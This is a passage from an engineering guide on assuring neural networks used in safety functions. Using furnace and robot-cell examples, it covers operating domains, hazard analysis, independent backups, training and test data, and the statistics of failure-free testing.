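| Load | Included | 40–100% of maximum | Mostly 70–90% | Fuel flow meter |
| Wall temperature | Included | Up to 1,200 °C | Rises during each shift | Thermocouple |
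| Soot on the window | Included | Up to 20% of light lost | Rises between weekly cleanings | Reference lamp |
| Start-up | Excluded | First 60 seconds | – | Burner controller |

The distribution matters because a network tested mostly at 80% load may have a good average score and still do badly at 40%.

In this format, "included" covers every combination of the included conditions, so the network must work at 40% load with the hottest walls and the dirtiest permitted window together. The developers may have plenty of data on each condition but none on the combination. Dividing three ranges into five bands each gives 125 combinations, and ten ranges would give nearly 10 million, which is too many to test.

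Any condition missing from the table is assumed to make no difference, and Werner and colleagues want developers to check that assumption. The furnace table, for instance, leaves out vibration. That may be harmless, or the camera may shake just when the flame becomes unstable.

Excluding a condition doesn't make the furnace safe in that condition. Under this scheme, operators must not use the system in an excluded condition, or must switch it off. But switching off a protective network leaves the furnace unprotected, so the fuel must be shut off too unless something else provides the protection. Someone or something also has to detect the condition. If the supplier adds hydrogen to the gas and the plant has no analyser, operators can't tell when the exclusion applies. If 2 demands in 100 arise at such times and the network misses them all, those misses alone give a failure probability of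 0.02, four times the target, however well the network works on ordinary gas.

The network will also accept images that normal operation should never produce. The IET distinguishes four groups of inputs: those the software can physically accept, those expected in operation, those caused by failures elsewhere in the system, and those altered by an attacker. For example, a frozen camera can keep sending a picture of a healthy flame. Ordinary code can detect that the picture has stopped changing and cut the fuel, so the developers don't need to rely on the network to detect the fault.

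The names for these tables can confuse people who move between industries. Car engineers call the conditions for the whole system its "operational design domain". EASA calls those conditions the "operational domain" and uses "operational design domain" only for the conditions for the learned component.

Werner and colleagues tried their method on PYCASX, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that uses networks to compress large tables of precalculated advice. The method produced a more detailed domain than earlier ones for the same use. The extra detail gives testers more to check, but even a detailed domain may omit an important condition.

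### Adapting hazard analysis to a network's own failures

Once a design includes a network, engineers have to look for ways it could fail. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) adapts four established methods for doing this, using the example of a driverless vehicle that carries parts around a factory. The vehicle steers by cameras and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. The worksheets are conceptual, so their figures are illustrative, not measurements from a real vehicle. Chambers works in HSE's Science Division, but the paper is not HSE policy.

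In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a design part by part, using guide words such as "none" or "too late" to identify what could go wrong. Chambers adds words for AI, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". In one example, the vehicle misinterprets a reflective floor as open space and hits someone. For the furnace, "too late" would prompt the team to consider the network taking ten seconds to recognise the instability. "Misinterpretation" might prompt them to consider glowing brickwork that the network mistakes for a flame, and "drift" a burner that wears until its normal flame no longer resembles the training images. The IET suggests including a data scientist in the team, because the other members may not know how such models fail.

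In failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), a team takes one component at a time and scores each possible failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. It multiplies the three scores to set priorities. Chambers gives the highest priority to a vision system that misreads its surroundings, at 9 × 5 × 7 = 315. An attack on the sensors that hides a real obstacle scores 10 × 2 × 8 = 160, below the 168 for a planning fault that causes erratic movements and longer journeys. A team that worked down the list would deal with the planning fault before the sensor attack, the most severe failure on the sheet. Reviewing every high-severity failure first would be safer, especially as nobody has good data on how often a new network fails.

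A fault tree starts with the accident and works back to its causes. In Chambers' tree for a collision, "insufficient or biased training data" appears in two places. A repeated cause matters most where one part of a system is supposed to back up another. If both parts learned from data that lacked people in dark clothing, they may miss the same person. Multiplying their failure probabilities would then make the system look much safer than it is.

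Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) does exactly this kind of multiplication. In Chambers' first scenario, a navigation error starts the sequence once in ten years. Four layers protect against a collision: the vehicle's anomaly detector, a remote operator, a separate LiDAR system and an emergency stop button. The LiDAR system fails one time in 100 and each of the others one time in ten. The resulting collision rate is

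0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001 a year,

which is ten times better than the target of 0.00001.

Chambers notes that the anomaly detector could fail together with the navigation system if both learned from similar data, but the calculation still gives it full credit. The worksheet also treats the emergency stop as independent because it is hard-wired, but someone has to press it, and that may be the same tired person who failed to use the remote override. Without credit for the anomaly detector or the button, the rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, ten times the target. Assuming independence lowered the calculated rate by a factor of 100. Chambers concludes that engineers cannot take the independence of protection layers for granted when AI is involved.

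### Usage levels and technology classes in TR 5469

These methods show how a network can contribute to an accident. TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reissued, gives one scheme for deciding what kind of evidence the network's role requires. The scheme combines six usage levels with three technology classes.

The class depends on whether engineers have suitable methods for the technology. In class I, they can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. In class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra methods that cover what the standards lack. In class III, no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently.

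| Usage level | Role of the AI | Furnace example | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, able to make its decisions automatically | Network cuts the fuel | Existing standards | Existing standards plus extra methods | No adequate methods known |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, unable to make its decisions | Network checks the trip's sensor for faults | Existing standards | Existing standards plus extra methods | No adequate methods known |
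| B1 | Development only, for a function that can decide automatically | Model writes the code for the trip | Existing standards | Existing standards plus extra methods | No adequate methods known |
| B2 | Development only, with no automatic decisions | Model suggests test cases | Existing standards | Existing standards plus extra methods | No adequate methods known |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | Network adjusts the air supply and so changes how often the flame becomes unstable | Existing standards | Existing standards plus extra methods | No adequate methods known |
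| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | Network on a separate computer reports fuel efficiency | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

Training has to finish before the network goes into use, except at level D, where the network is allowed to keep learning in operation.

One component can contain parts from different classes. The code that multiplies a network's weights can be class I, while ISO/IEC expect the deep learning model to be class II or III. The boundary between classes II and III depends on whether suitable methods exist, so it may move as research advances, and assessors may reasonably disagree about it. To support a claim of class II, a developer should be able to list the properties the network needs and the method that will establish each one.

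The next edition of IEC 61508 is likely to build on these classes. The revision is well advanced, since IEC closed voting on part 5 on 13 November 2026. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the draft of part 1, applies to class I software, and to class II only in combination with TS 22440, which is also still a draft. It does allow engineers to assign a safety integrity level (SIL) to the hardware that runs class III software, so a buyer cannot treat a SIL 3 rating on a computer as evidence about the network running on it.

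### Adding a conventional backup

ISO/IEC prefers systems that stay safe when the AI fails over systems that rely only on better AI. The simplest way to build the first kind is to add protection that contains no learned model.

Suppose the furnace also has a pressure switch that cuts the fuel when the pressure in the combustion chamber swings too far. It has its own wiring and its own fuel valve, and it fails on 1 demand in 20. An explosion now requires the network and the switch to fail on the same demand. If their failures are independent, the network's target becomes

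0.005 ÷ 0.05 = 0.1.

The requirement now allows the network to miss one demand in ten instead of one in 200, and dozens of test episodes instead of hundreds may be enough to support the claim that it meets this limit.

A target of 0.1 is at the very edge of SIL 1, but the system would still not be exempt from IEC 61508. The BSI draft excludes systems that need less than SIL 1 only where one system alone is enough to meet the tolerable risk, and the furnace needs both systems.

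The calculation also depends on the two systems failing independently. Suppose 2 demands in 100 defeat both. A weak flame might flicker too gently to trip the pressure switch while looking to the camera like a normal flame at low load. On the other 98 demands, the systems fail independently at the rates above. The combined probability of failure is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.025.

That is five times the target, or an explosion about every 400 years instead of every 2,000. Better performance on the other 98 demands cannot fix this, because the shared failures alone are four times the target. The engineers have to find what the systems have in common and remove it. If they cut the shared failures to 1 demand in 500, the network can miss about 6% of the remaining demands and the furnace will still meet its target.

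A shared valve can easily cause such failures. Two detectors that close the same valve will both be useless if it sticks, even if the detectors are entirely different.

A backup can also take over from a network that controls equipment when a monitor detects that the network has gone wrong. This works only if the monitor catches the fault, whereas the pressure switch acts whether or not anyone has noticed a fault in the network. The backup must also be able to put or keep the equipment in a safe state. A furnace is usually safe with the fuel off, but an aircraft in flight needs a backup that can keep flying it.

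### Limiting what the network can command

Engineers can also let a network choose within limits that conventional software enforces. For example, a network might adjust a furnace's air supply while a simple program rejects any setting that would give the flame too little air. ISO/IEC point out that tight limits can make the network pointless, because the limits end up determining its behaviour.

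Fixed limits are also unsuitable for equipment that takes time to respond. A robot arm moving at 1 metre per second, with brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second each second, travels another 25 centimetres before it stops, so a rule that cuts the motor at the edge of a forbidden zone acts too late. The limit must depend on both speed and position, so that the arm can still stop in time from any state the software permits. Control engineers can prove this for some systems using mathematical tools called barrier functions, but the proof depends on an accurate model of the arm and a reliable measurement of its position.

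Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a trial of a protective "envelope" around a learned robot controller, developed for Hitachi. A simulated arm had to move a workpiece while a person entered its workspace in various ways. The researchers ran 10,000 scenarios and measured how often the run ended safely and how often the arm finished the job. Each protective measure increased the proportion of safe runs, and all of them together worked better than any one alone. The arm completed fewer jobs, however, because the envelope sometimes stepped in when the controller would have finished safely. Fraunhofer IKS considered the lost productivity acceptable. The results come from a simplified simulation, and a real person may move in ways the simulated one did not.

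Limits on the output would not help the furnace network much. It has only two outputs, cut the fuel or leave it on, and both are permissible. A limiter could reject a wrong "leave it on" only if it received independent evidence that the flame was unstable, which would make it a second detector.

### Using diverse channels

If no conventional detector is good enough, developers can use two neural networks. Suppose each misses 7% of unstable flames and either can cut the fuel. If they fail independently, the probability that both miss an unstable flame is 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0049, just within the original target. If the second network also misses half of the flames that the first misses, the probability is 0.035, seven times the target.

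Two networks of the same design, trained from different starting weights, are unlikely to be very independent of each other. ISO/IEC suggest using different teams, training data, labelling rules, hardware and sensors. Different sensors probably help most on the furnace. If soot hides the flame from the camera, no network can find it in the images, but a second network that uses sound might still detect it. But if the same specialist labelled both sets of recordings and misunderstood one kind of instability, both networks would learn the mistake.

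The effect of adding a second network also depends on the voting rule. Allowing either network to cut the fuel reduces missed flames but increases false alarms. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms but, if the networks fail independently, would raise the chance of a missed flame to about 13.5%. A team that requires agreement to stop nuisance shutdowns could therefore make the furnace more dangerous.

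### Using a network only for advice

A network can also inform operators while a conventional system performs the safety function. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a design of this kind for ships that take on compressed hydrogen as fuel. When hydrogen leaks, the AI estimates the leak rate and forecasts how the gas will spread, with a range of uncertainty. This gives operators a chance to act before the concentration reaches 4%, the lowest at which hydrogen burns in air. At 4%, an independent conventional system shuts down the transfer automatically.

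The researchers had no open data from ships, so they used measurements of hydrogen released in an open-ended channel. The average error in forecast concentration was about 0.018, compared with a sensor precision of 0.01. A ship's compartment has a different shape and different ventilation, so the result is encouraging for the method but doesn't show how accurate it would be on any particular ship.

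Flehmig and colleagues classify the forecaster as level D, because the emergency shutdown doesn't depend on it. Level C seems a better fit. The forecaster is meant to help operators avoid an emergency shutdown, and ISO/IEC's example of level C is a change in the demand on a safety system. A falsely reassuring forecast could also lead operators to ignore a leak they would otherwise have stopped. The classification matters because class III technology is allowed at level D but not at level C. The forecaster and the shutdown also use the same sensor readings in this design, so one faulty sensor could both mislead the operators and delay the shutdown.

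### When a network is the only protection

Some experts think that a network should never carry a safety function alone. The main argument for this comes from Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They argue that engineers who assure a critical component need to understand its behaviour almost completely, and they consider this infeasible for machine learning. In the 2025 revision, they add that testing cannot replace this understanding where people need very high confidence. If neither understanding nor testing can provide enough confidence, engineers have to get it from the rest of the system. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) therefore want engineers to pursue "safe use of AI" before "safe AI".

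The argument is persuasive for demanding targets but weaker for modest ones. At SIL 4, a furnace function may fail on at most one demand in 10,000, and no developer will collect enough examples of unstable flames to demonstrate that. If a function may fail on one demand in ten, a few dozen well-chosen tests can provide real evidence even though nobody understands the weights. The TR 5469 scheme also does not impose a ban, since it allows class II technology at level A1 with extra methods.

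The harder objection is that some tasks have no conventional solution. A simple program can calculate whether a vehicle will stop before it reaches a pedestrian, but first something has to detect the pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, acknowledge that an autonomous vehicle needs an accurate model of its surroundings and gets it from learned perception, whose accuracy they believe nobody can assure. Flehmig and colleagues likewise note that conventional safety controllers may not handle images reliably. The IET doubts that AI can be trusted enough to replace conventional safety systems, but accepts that occasional wrong decisions may be worth tolerating where the consequences are low, or where AI detects serious threats that nothing could detect before.

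When a company says that no conventional method will work, it often means that none will work with the current layout. A robot needs a camera and a network if it must recognise people, but putting it behind a fence removes that need. Radio tags could reveal workers near a truck without a learned model, although they would miss a visitor without a tag. A company should rule out such changes before it concludes that only a network will work.

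If it does reach that conclusion, much depends on what the network replaces. Suppose trucks reverse in a quarry where barriers keep people away, and one person a year still walks into a truck's path. A camera-based neural network that stops the truck nine times in ten would cut these dangerous encounters to one every ten years. If the company then removes the barriers to save space, and 20 people a year walk behind the trucks, the same network will miss two of them every year, twice as many as before the company installed it.

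## Data and training as controlled parts of the design

Even when engineers carefully specify a network's task and operating domain, the training data take the place of much of the detailed specification. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) treats the data and learning settings as the source of most, if not all, of a learned component's low-level requirements.

Suppose a neural network must use camera images to stop a robot when someone enters its cell, and the specification only requires the network to detect "a person". Whether an arm reaching over the fence counts as a person may depend on the labels on a few dozen training images. If a contractor relabels those images and the developers retrain the network, the requirement has changed even though nobody has edited the specification. Changes to the data therefore need the same approval and records as changes to a design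 drawing.

### Writing requirements for data

The operating domain is the natural starting point, and Werner and colleagues describe it as the framework for selecting, collecting and preparing data. In practice, developers often start elsewhere. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) links unclear criteria for completeness to data selection habits that developed over time. Developers who cannot specify the data also cannot trace a safety goal through to the finished system.

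*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) gives a worked example for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. Its developers drew up a matrix linking their data requirements to the system's safety requirements. One data requirement allows only a single pedestrian in any image that contains pedestrians. The training data also leave out heavy snow because it is outside the operating domain. Once such decisions are written down, an assessor can challenge them, for instance by asking what happens when two people cross together. An entry in the matrix shows only that a data requirement at least partly covers a safety requirement, so the assessor still has to judge whether the coverage is enough.

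SMIRK's developers organised their requirements under four criteria from *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019). The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) uses the same four.

| Criterion | Meaning | How the robot-cell data could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data match the intended operating domain | The developers took images at head height, but the camera will hang from the ceiling |
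| Completeness | The data cover the whole domain, including combinations of conditions | Nobody recorded people in dark clothing under poor light |
| Balance | The data set has suitable proportions of each class and feature | Nine images in ten show the same technician |
| Accuracy | The measurements and labels are correct | Labellers marked some half-hidden people as "nobody" |

Developers can check balance by counting what is in the data set, but to check completeness they have to compare the data with the conditions in which the system will be used. A set with 500 images of people and 500 of an empty cell is balanced by class. It is still incomplete if the cell lights were on in every image with a person and off in all the others, and the network may then learn to detect the lights instead of the people.

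AMLAS gives the example of checking the data for a road-sign reader. With 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, there are 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might show that the data contain no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. In most practical systems, developers cannot fill every gap, so they have to list the remaining gaps and explain why each is acceptable.

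EASA's March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, sets the more manageable target of covering all pairs of operating parameters when evaluating the trained network. The sign reader has only 1,107 pairs of values, and each image covers six of them. But testing pairs can miss a fault that appears only when three conditions occur together.

### Normal use and dangerous cases

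A data set can match normal use closely and contain almost nothing dangerous. Suppose that in 1 entry in 1,000, someone comes into the robot cell on hands and knees to pick up a dropped part. If the developers record 600 entries at random, the probability that none of them shows a crawling person is

0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55.

They would need about 3,000 entries for a 95% chance of recording even one example, and one example is too few to divide between training and testing. There may also be many such conditions. If ten different conditions each occur in 1 entry in 1,000, a random set of 600 will on average contain no example of five or six of them. A network that misses people in all ten conditions fails on about 1% of entries, which is the most that SIL 2 allows.

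Developers therefore have to look for dangerous cases or stage them safely. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) recommends training the network on more examples of higher-risk inputs, so that it makes fewer errors on them. Under AMLAS, the people who collect the final test data should also try to make the network fail. Its example is a car using full beam in fog, on a rainy and icy day, with another vehicle approaching on the wrong side of the road. This is within the car's operating domain, but data from normal driving are unlikely to include it.

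EASA wants the training, tuning and test sets all to be representative, which it describes as being made up of independent samples that follow the right distribution. That is hard to reconcile with deliberately adding rare cases. The DEEL certification workgroup's *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) asks whether every set needs to be representative. It warns that relaxing the rule for training data removes one level of checking and may mean developers discover weak data late.

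For test data, Paven (1996), in *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, offers a way to have both. Developers can include extra dangerous cases and then weight the results by how often each case occurs in use. Suppose the robot team tests 500 ordinary entries and 100 staged entries by crawling people. The network misses 1 of the ordinary entries and 20 of the staged ones. The raw miss rate of 21 in 600, or 3.5%, is misleading because crawling makes up a sixth of the test but only a thousandth of real entries. The weighted rate is

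0.999 × 0.002 + 0.001 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0022.

The team needs to report both the overall 0.22% and the 20% for crawling people. A manager who sees only the overall figure might let technicians crawl in more often, and that figure would then be wrong because it depends on how often people crawl.

Adding rare cases to the training data makes the network overestimate how likely those cases are in use. Suppose half the training images show a person, but in use only one image in 1,000 does. An output of "90% likely to be a person" means odds of 9 to 1 in the training mixture. Paven recommends correcting such outputs with Bayes' theorem, which here multiplies the odds by 1/999 and gives a probability of about 0.9%. Developers have to make this correction before they show the figure to an operator or use it to choose a stopping threshold.

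### Collecting and cleaning data

Nabney and colleagues estimate that collecting and preparing data takes up to 40% of development time. Paven advises developers to collect data under the conditions in which the network will operate, and to check whether measurement methods changed during a long collection period. AMLAS requires a log of decisions, including any use of equipment that is similar but not identical to the final system. For the robot cell, the log should record whether the training images came from the same model of camera as the final system uses.

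Cleaning the data can remove the very events that matter. Paven gives the example of a sensor that returns no reading above a certain value. If a pressure sensor does this, deleting incomplete records deletes every high-pressure event, and filling each gap with the average reading makes those events look normal. EASA lists both methods as possible ways to handle missing values, so developers need to find out why values are missing before choosing one. Paven points out that if they treat the test data the same way, the test may not reveal the error.

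Outliers need similar care. Paven recommends that developers remove them because a single wild reading can badly distort training. But a rare plant failure can look exactly like one, and a network trained without examples of that failure will be unreliable when it happens. Statistics alone can't distinguish the two, so someone who knows the plant should review the list of deletions.

### Labelling and checking labels

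Labels need written rules too. In one of AMLAS's examples, a network must locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres. A person is wider than a point, so the labellers need to know which part to mark. AMLAS suggests the part closest to the road. The robot team needs a similar rule for an arm over the fence. If a contractor does the labelling, EASA expects the developer to set the quality the contractor must achieve.

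Even specialists can produce poor labels. AMLAS cites a study by Krause and colleagues in which three retinal specialists first labelled images by majority vote and later discussed their disagreements until they agreed on a label. The same model made 30% fewer errors with the second set of labels. Some errors that developers blame on a network may therefore come from the labels.

Label errors also limit what a test can prove. If 1% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect network will appear to fail 1% of the time, so the test cannot demonstrate a failure rate of 0.5%. A network that has learned the labellers' mistakes will score better than the perfect one.

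AMLAS suggests having at least three people agree on each label, or having an expert check a random sample. If three labellers each mislabel 2% of images and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong on only about 0.12%. This improvement largely disappears if all three follow the same bad instruction, so it is worth checking the instructions before paying for more labellers.

### Keeping test data separate

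Developers fit the weights on one set of data, compare different networks and settings on a second, and keep a third for testing the network they choose. The names of these sets vary, and "validation" is especially confusing because safety engineers use it to mean checking that a finished system meets its users' needs.

| Use | EASA's name | AMLAS's name |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the weights | Training set | Development data |
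| Comparing networks and settings | Validation set | Development data |
| Developers' own test of candidate networks | – | Internal test data |
| Final test | Test set | Verification data |

AMLAS recommends hiding the verification data from the developers. If they know which images the network failed on, they may correct its performance on those images without fixing the wider weakness. More critical networks need more independence between developers and testers, possibly including a separate test team or organisation.

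Keeping the files apart is not enough if their contents are nearly identical. Suppose the robot team has 100 recordings of 20 frames each. Half the recordings show a person and half show an empty cell, and the pallets and lighting differ between recordings. Now imagine a network that memorises each background and its label but learns nothing about people.

If the team puts a random fifth of all frames in the test set, almost every test frame will closely resemble frames in the training set. The network scores 100% by recognising the backgrounds. If the team instead puts each whole recording in one set or the other, every test background is new, and the network scores about 50%, no better than guessing.

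A real network would probably learn something about people as well, so its score would be less inflated, but the frame-by-frame test could not show by how much. Developers call this problem data leakage. A simple check for duplicates can miss it. EASA requires that the test set share no data point with the other sets, but neighbouring frames are technically different data points. Paven gives a better rule for data recorded over time: split them into continuous blocks, because measurements taken close together tend to be similar. For the robot cell, the safest approach is to keep all frames from an event in the same set and, if possible, to test on days, people and sites that do not appear in the training data.

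Altered copies can leak in the same way. In another AMLAS example, developers rotate each chest X-ray in steps of one degree, up to 15 degrees, to get more training data. They need to split the images by patient before making the copies, because otherwise versions of one patient's X-ray will end up on both sides of the split.

Repeated testing also makes a test set less reliable. Suppose 20 networks each miss 5% of entries and the developers try them all on the same 100 test entries. If the networks' errors are independent, there is about a 92% chance that at least one network will miss two entries or fewer. If the developers choose that network, its true miss rate of 5% will look like 2% or less. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) accept that developers may test several models on one set, but warn that doing so without careful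 control can invalidate claims about how well the models perform on new data. EASA adds that if a test leads developers to change the data or the training, they may need a new test set. A project plan should therefore allow for collecting more than one test set.

### Baselines, repeated runs and training records

A test score means little without something to compare it with. If a person appears in only one frame in 1,000, a program that always outputs "nobody" is correct on 99.9% of frames but never stops the robot. A system advertised as 99.9% accurate may be no better than that program.

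Paven advises developers to try simple statistical models, such as linear regression, before a neural network, and to use ordinary code for any part of the task it can do easily. A simple model is easier to assess if it performs well enough to use. If it doesn't, developers can use its score as a baseline to measure how much the network's added complexity improves the results. The developers of Questar, the sleep monitor described earlier, compared their networks with linear models and found that the networks performed significantly better.

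The repeated training runs that Nabney and colleagues recommend also show how much the result depends on chance. If nine runs produce networks that miss about 1% of entries and a tenth produces one that misses 6%, the team can deliver one of the nine, but it may get another bad one the next time it retrains. Reporting only the best run, or the average, would hide this risk. EASA asks for a wider analysis of stability, which can include replacing some data points, adding noise or introducing labelling errors. If changing a handful of labels makes a large difference, the team probably has too few examples of that kind.

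Another person should be able to repeat the chosen training run. Paven calls for records of the data sets, algorithms, learning rate, stopping rule and random starting values, so that repeating the training gives exactly the same result. EASA calls for version control of the collected data, the three sets and the tools that processed them. Graphics processors can produce slightly different results from one run to the next, so developers should also keep the final weights. After an accident, these records would let an investigator check whether the network had been trained on a crawling person.

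### Synthetic data

Some events, such as a child stepping in front of a fast car, are too dangerous or expensive to record, so developers use simulators or altered versions of real images. Simulated images can also come with exact labels, which avoids human labelling errors. But the IET cautions that synthetic data can only be as representative as the model that generates them. If a simulator's designer didn't think to include reflective jackets, none will appear in the simulated images, however many are generated.

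When a dataset mixes real and simulated samples, the simulated ones often contain a higher proportion of hazards, because developers use the simulator to produce hazardous scenes. AMLAS warns that a network may then learn to rely on flaws in the simulated images instead of the features that make a scene hazardous. In an extreme case, every image of a crawling person is simulated and every image of an empty cell is real. A network that only distinguished simulated images from photographs would score perfectly on test data made in the same way, but would miss every real crawling person. Adding simulated images of the empty cell would make this shortcut less useful, but only a test with real people, with the robot disabled, would show whether the network had learned to detect them.

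EASA similarly recommends that test data ideally be real, with synthetic data added where necessary, for example for conditions beyond an aircraft's normal flight limits. It makes an exception for networks that imitate an existing high-fidelity model, because that model is what they are supposed to reproduce. These recommendations date from 2024, and EASA has not yet finalised its binding rules. Under AMLAS, developers who use a simulator should record its settings and show that its differences from reality do not matter for safety. The simulator may need its own approval, in which case some of the assurance work shifts to approving it.

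### Networks trained by an outside supplier

Many developers start with a network that someone else has trained. The early layers of an image network often detect features, such as edges and colours, that are useful for many tasks. Developers can keep those layers, replace the last ones and train the new layers on their own images. This method, called transfer learning, reduces the number of examples they need. The IET notes that transfer learning may not be possible with custom sensors, because suitable pretrained networks rarely exist or their owners consider them too sensitive to share.

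Transfer learning, which adapts an already trained network to a new task, doesn't reduce the assurance work as much as the training work. EASA applies nearly all its data and training objectives to the adapted network, and also wants developers to examine the original one. The buyer of a ready-made network has to compare the conditions it was intended for with the new operating domain, disable unneeded functions and prepare a test set. The buyer may rely on the supplier's documents for much of the evidence about training. If those documents are inadequate, the buyer has to meet the objectives in another way, which may be impossible without the training data.

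Leakage is also harder to rule out. If the supplier trained the network on millions of public images, a buyer who tests it on public images may reuse some of them. New recordings from the buyer's own site avoid this problem, but they do not reveal whether someone tampered with the supplier's data, an attack that EASA calls poisoning.

Suppliers may also update their networks. A 2026 EASA paper for a meeting of ICAO, the United Nations aviation body, lists model updates among the changes that AI systems may be sensitive to. A buyer should therefore fix the version in the contract and treat any update as a design change. Buyers who use two networks to back each other up should also check whether both started from the same pretrained network, because two such networks may share weaknesses even if different teams finished them.

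### Can anyone prove that data are representative?

Critics can fairly object that guidance requires "representative" data without giving an objective test for it. Nabney and colleagues acknowledged in the 1990s that few such tests existed. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* describes representativeness as uncertain at best and sometimes impossible to achieve. EASA admits that assessing completeness usually takes extensive expert judgement, and has supported the MLEAP research project to find better methods.

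Statistical tests can help with simple properties. Suppose site records show that 30% of entries to the robot cell happen at night, so a set of 600 should contain about 180 night entries. If it contains only 120, the chi-square statistic, a standard measure of mismatch, is

(120 − 180)² ÷ 180 + (480 − 420)² ÷ 420 ≈ 28.6.

The test statistic would exceed 3.84 by chance only about one time in 20, so the data clearly do not match the site. But a set with exactly 180 night entries would pass even if the same two technicians appeared in every one. EASA considers such tests too shallow for images, because nobody can list every possible background. The tests also require reliable figures for what happens on site, which developers often lack.

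Tests can therefore show that data are unrepresentative in a particular way, but not that they are representative in every way that matters. They are still worth doing because they catch mistakes. EASA advises developers to set the requirements for a test before choosing it, so that they don't pick one that happens to favour their data. Technicians and operators can also look through the recordings and name missing situations.

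How much the system relies on the network has to reflect the remaining uncertainty. The DEEL white paper suggests redundancy and monitoring in the wider system as one way to handle it. A conventional backup, like the furnace's pressure switch, can help even in conditions that nobody thought to record.

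## What testing can show about failure rates

The furnace network must miss no more than one in 200 episodes of instability. Engineers can test this by giving it episodes it has never seen and counting the misses. Catching 20 in a row proves little, because a network that misses one in 20 would do that about a third of the time.

### How many demands a failure-free test needs

Suppose a safety function fails on each demand with probability p. It handles one demand correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers often choose n so that a function whose failure probability is exactly at the limit has only a 5% chance of passing:

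(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. For the furnace's original target of 0.005, the network must catch about 600 episodes without a miss. If the independent pressure switch relaxes the target to 0.1, about 30 episodes are enough.

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives failure-free test sizes for the limits in IEC 61508. Showing with 95% confidence that a network's probability of failure per demand is below p takes about 3 ÷ p demands without a failure, and 99% confidence takes about 4.6 ÷ p. If one failure is allowed, 95% confidence takes about 4.74 ÷ p demands, because a network that fails with probability p would then have only a 5% chance of failing at most once.

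| Highest acceptable probability of failure on demand | No failures, 95% confidence | One failure, 95% confidence | No failures, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 47 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 475 | 460 |
| 0.005 | 600 | 950 | 920 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 4,750 | 4,600 |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 47,500 | 46,000 |

The 95% means that a network with a failure probability of 0.005 or more would pass at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a network that passes has a 95% chance of meeting its target.

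A good network can easily fail such a test. A network that misses one episode in 1,000, a fifth of the allowed rate, has only a 55% chance of catching 600 in a row. If the test instead uses 950 episodes and allows one miss, the same network's chance of passing rises to about 75%.

The team has to choose the plan before the test starts. Suppose it intends to stop at 600 but extends the test to 950 when it sees one miss. A network with a failure rate at the limit of 0.005 can then pass with either no misses in 600 or one in 950. Its chance of passing rises to about 7.5%, so the confidence falls below 95%.

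Dangerous instability occurs about once every ten years on this furnace, so waiting for 600 real demands would take 6,000 years. The team has to collect recordings from many similar furnaces or provoke instability safely on a test rig.

For functions that act continuously, the same formula gives the required test time in hours. Showing that a system has no more than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, the highest rate that SIL 3 allows, takes 30 million failure-free hours, or about 3,400 years. Testing a hundred copies side by side would still take about 34 years.

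### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the demands are independent and represent real use, that the network stays the same, and that the testers notice every failure.

Independence between test demands is easy to lose. Suppose the team provokes 600 instabilities over 30 shifts, 20 in each. Fuel, soot and burner wear barely change within a shift, so a network that catches the first instability will probably catch the other 19. In the extreme case, where the network catches all or none of the instabilities in a shift, the test contains only 30 independent demands and supports a claimed failure rate of 0.1 per demand, not 0.005. Making 20 altered copies of each of 30 recordings causes the same problem.

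Software that carries information over from one demand to the next can also stop test results from being independent. Ladkin and Littlewood report that the Linux operating system leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to supply starting values for its random numbers, so successive runs don't begin from the same state. A network that averages over recent frames also retains information, which testers need to reset or reproduce realistically.

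Ladkin and Littlewood insist that test inputs must have the same distribution as future inputs, not just a similar one. They describe software with a maintenance mode that a rare combination of inputs switches on. That combination doesn't appear in the software's operating records, because nobody counts maintenance as normal use. If a new application occasionally produces it, the software will fail there despite its excellent record.

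Engineers might build the furnace test from instabilities they know how to provoke. If the test leaves out weak flames, which make up 1% of real demands, a network that misses all of them could pass without an error and still fail at twice the permitted rate in use.

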